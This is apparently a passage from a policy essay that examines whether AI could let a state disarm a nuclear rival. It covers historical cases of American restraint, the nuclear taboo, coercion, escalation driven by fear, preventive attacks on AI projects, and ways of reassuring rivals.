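Fearon doubts that partial success in disarming a rival would bring much political power. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival usually does.

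### Cases in which the United States held back

During the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. President Truman's government rejected the idea. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

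Moral objections were only part of the reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and a 1949 military study concluded that the planned atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might also have overrun western Europe. The American decision not to attack is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do if it expected a quick and complete victory.

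The United States came closer to a disarming strike in 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, helped plan a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few long-range weapons. The planners thought the attack might work, but they could not rule out that surviving Soviet weapons would kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy did not order it.

Kennedy also considered action against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he had Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964, Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

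China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons in 1964, so fear of them cannot explain why the United States decided not to attack China's nuclear programme. American officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and they expected bombing to delay the programme without ending it. Their knowledge of the programme was also incomplete, and analysts wrongly expected the first bomb to use plutonium rather than uranium.

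Other governments have been less restrained towards countries without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. No government has yet faced the choice some AI forecasters describe, between striking a nuclear rival, with lasting victory very likely, and gradually losing its lead.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when losing to an opponent that had none, as the United States was in Vietnam. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to the nuclear taboo, which she regards as a moral belief. Others put more weight on self-interest, since a state that used nuclear weapons would set a precedent and might lose its allies.

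Under Tan's rule, the taboo raises *I*, the cost of attacking. If *I* rose from 1 to 21, a leader with a 99 per cent chance of success would need a prize of about 22 instead of 2 to justify an attack. The taboo therefore matters most when the attacker is confident of escaping retaliation, because little else then deters it.

The public may restrain leaders less than this history suggests. In a survey experiment published in 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Most approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. But answering a survey is much easier than ordering an attack, and Iran in the scenario could not destroy American cities in return.

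AI could also weaken the taboo by changing how an attack is carried out. The smaller, more accurate warheads that pimpale describes would kill fewer people, and an attacker that relied on malware, drones and conventional missiles might not break the taboo at all. Any strike on Russia or China would still risk nuclear retaliation, and a leader who ordered one would have to explain that risk to their public and allies.

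### Coercion without a strike

A state that could disarm its rival might prefer to threaten a strike and demand concessions, as in Pimpale's open route to dominance. If the threat succeeds, the state gets much of what a strike would have gained, without a war.

Such threats have a mixed record. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, cites two later attempts at nuclear blackmail, by the United States in the Taiwan Strait crisis and by Pakistan in the Kargil War. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Word of such hints probably helped bring China back to border talks.

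China gave up little by agreeing to talk. A demand to surrender its nuclear weapons would be much harder to accept, because without them it would have no protection against the next demand. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter of the same collection, notes that promises of good behaviour can be as hard to believe as threats. The target state has to believe that the attacker will strike if it refuses and leave it alone if it complies.

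Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that fear of retaliation has made it hard for states to impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is about 7 per cent the size of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons. AI-based coercion would have to overcome the same problem. If the target state believes that even a few of its weapons would survive, it can answer a threat to its existence by threatening to use them.

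### How fear changes a rival's behaviour

A state can react dangerously to a disarming capability that does not exist. Mueller argues that AI's effect on stability depends less on what the technology can do than on what leaders believe and expect. Fear alone is not enough to cause a war, since leaders must also decide that force will improve their situation. But they may choose a risky war if peace looks worse, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

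China's response to Soviet hints of an attack in 1969 shows how dangerous the fear of an attack can be. That October, its leaders left Beijing and put the armed forces on high alert. No attack came, but two nuclear states with a disputed border were then much closer to an accidental war.

**Larger arsenals.** A frightened state can build more weapons so that some will survive an attack. Whether this makes the standoff more stable depends on which weapons it builds. Submarines can wait out an attack, but vulnerable silo missiles that also threaten the rival's silos give both sides a reason to fire early. Fearon attributes Russian projects such as the Poseidon torpedo partly to concern about American missile defence, so even a defence that does not yet work can lead a rival to build new weapons.

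**Launch on warning** makes a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose a state's normal procedures carry a one in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, and launch on warning raises it to one in 100. Over 20 years, the chance would be about 18 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If a real disarming strike were much less likely than that, launch on warning would make the state less safe.

Fear can also make a false alarm more believable. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An officer who believed that AI had made small, precise attacks possible might judge the same report to be real, and might mistake a failed satellite or a computer fault for the first stage of a strike.

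A state can protect itself against the loss of its leaders by giving more commanders authority to launch, but this also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake or without permission. According to the War on the Rocks article, a government that fears decapitation may even think it rational to let a machine decide, though most leaders would probably refuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise treats automated launch as a less serious danger than arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

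Two commentaries from September 2026 express more general alarm. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects international security to become more dangerous over the next 15 years, "perhaps unacceptably so". Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks AI makes it possible to track submarines and mobile missiles, and compares this to a car insurer learning a customer's habits from a phone app. But a missile crew tries to avoid being tracked, unlike a customer who installs the app in return for a discount. Bracken also expects rivals to copy or counter each new advantage quickly. That would make a lasting monopoly less likely, but it could tempt a leader to use an advantage before it disappeared.

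Kimball, in the other Arms Control Association commentary, is less concerned with a planned disarming strike. He worries that AI will shorten the time for human judgement and give commanders under pressure options that leave out creative ways to avoid escalation. He also warns that AI-planned attacks on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India made such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. India has denied hitting a nuclear storage site. Kimball wants nuclear states to keep humans in control of launch decisions, build automatic barriers to escalation into their command systems and move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The last will be the hardest to accept for states that fear a disarming strike.

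### Attacks on AI projects

A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear weapons could attack the AI project before that happens. Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers. The methods range from hacking and sabotage to assassination and missile strikes. Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

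Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could prevent any state from racing to superintelligence alone. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States builds superintelligence | 70% |
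| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of such a delay. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States backs down. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's judgements, and he acknowledges that the steps affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

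Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is compatible with Delaney's estimates, because many of the attacks he considers, such as hacking a data centre or cutting its cables, would fall short of war. Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that the state with AGI would have better weapons and would know what its AI could do, while a state that was behind would have to guess what its rival's AI could do.

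American analysts are already discussing preventive action. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It includes military strikes on data centres among the options to consider. It also argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which weakens the case for risking a strike.

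A state would struggle to say in advance what would trigger such an attack, because no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the strategy partly for this reason and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Delaney replies that an unclear threshold can still deter, and that a state could begin with small acts of sabotage to show how seriously it took the matter. But small attacks are easier to deny, and a government that doesn't know who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

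Fear can also speed up the AI race. If the rival is going to deploy a dangerous AI anyway, a state gains no safety by holding back, because a global catastrophe would harm it just as much whichever side deployed first. Tan therefore finds that increasing the severity of the catastrophe does not slow the race. This result assumes that the race is already under way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country can influence whether its rival races at all, and that racing makes a preventive war more likely.

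### Reassurance

A leading state could reduce these dangers by persuading its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. They don't assume that AI will make disarmament possible, since a rival could still attack if it merely believed that AI might do so.

They consider two ways to make a promise believable. A costly signal gives the United States something to lose, such as its reputation, if it breaks its word. A "foreclosure guarantee" makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack, even if a later government wants to. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models and changing who can authorise their use.

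A future shift in power makes it harder for a state to show that it is restrained and to commit to staying that way. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that expects to dominate the world, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop pretending. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. A government's intentions may also change, because leaders are replaced and power can change the people who hold it. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said or did beforehand could fully bind it.

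Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. They think real rivals will be less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30 per cent chance that AI can provide such power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it first and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy their government. The combined risk is 6 per cent. If American reassurance halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 3 per cent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish. If Chinese leaders were certain that AI could provide such power and that the United States would get it first, the same reassurance would still leave a 20 per cent risk.

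Mueller suggests that the leading state should also avoid exaggerating what its AI could do to a rival's military. That is difficult in the United States, where AI companies attract investment by making dramatic predictions and have more influence on public expectations than the government. Some forms of reassurance conflict with self-protection. Leaving data centres vulnerable might show a rival that the United States could not safely betray it, but would make the centres easier to attack.

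A state can make itself harder to hurt instead of relying on promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, without trying to win or slow the AI race. A country that could survive falling behind for a while would have less reason to attack whoever was ahead.

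The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent from nuclear arms control for giving up a threatening capability. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile defence sites each, later reduced to one. Both sides could use satellites to check compliance. The United States withdrew in 2002, which Fearon lists among the likely causes of Russia's new weapons.

A similar treaty could limit interceptors in orbit, which other countries can count. It would be much less useful against image analysis or codebreaking, which satellites cannot observe, so a state worried about those methods would have to rely mainly on changing its own forces.
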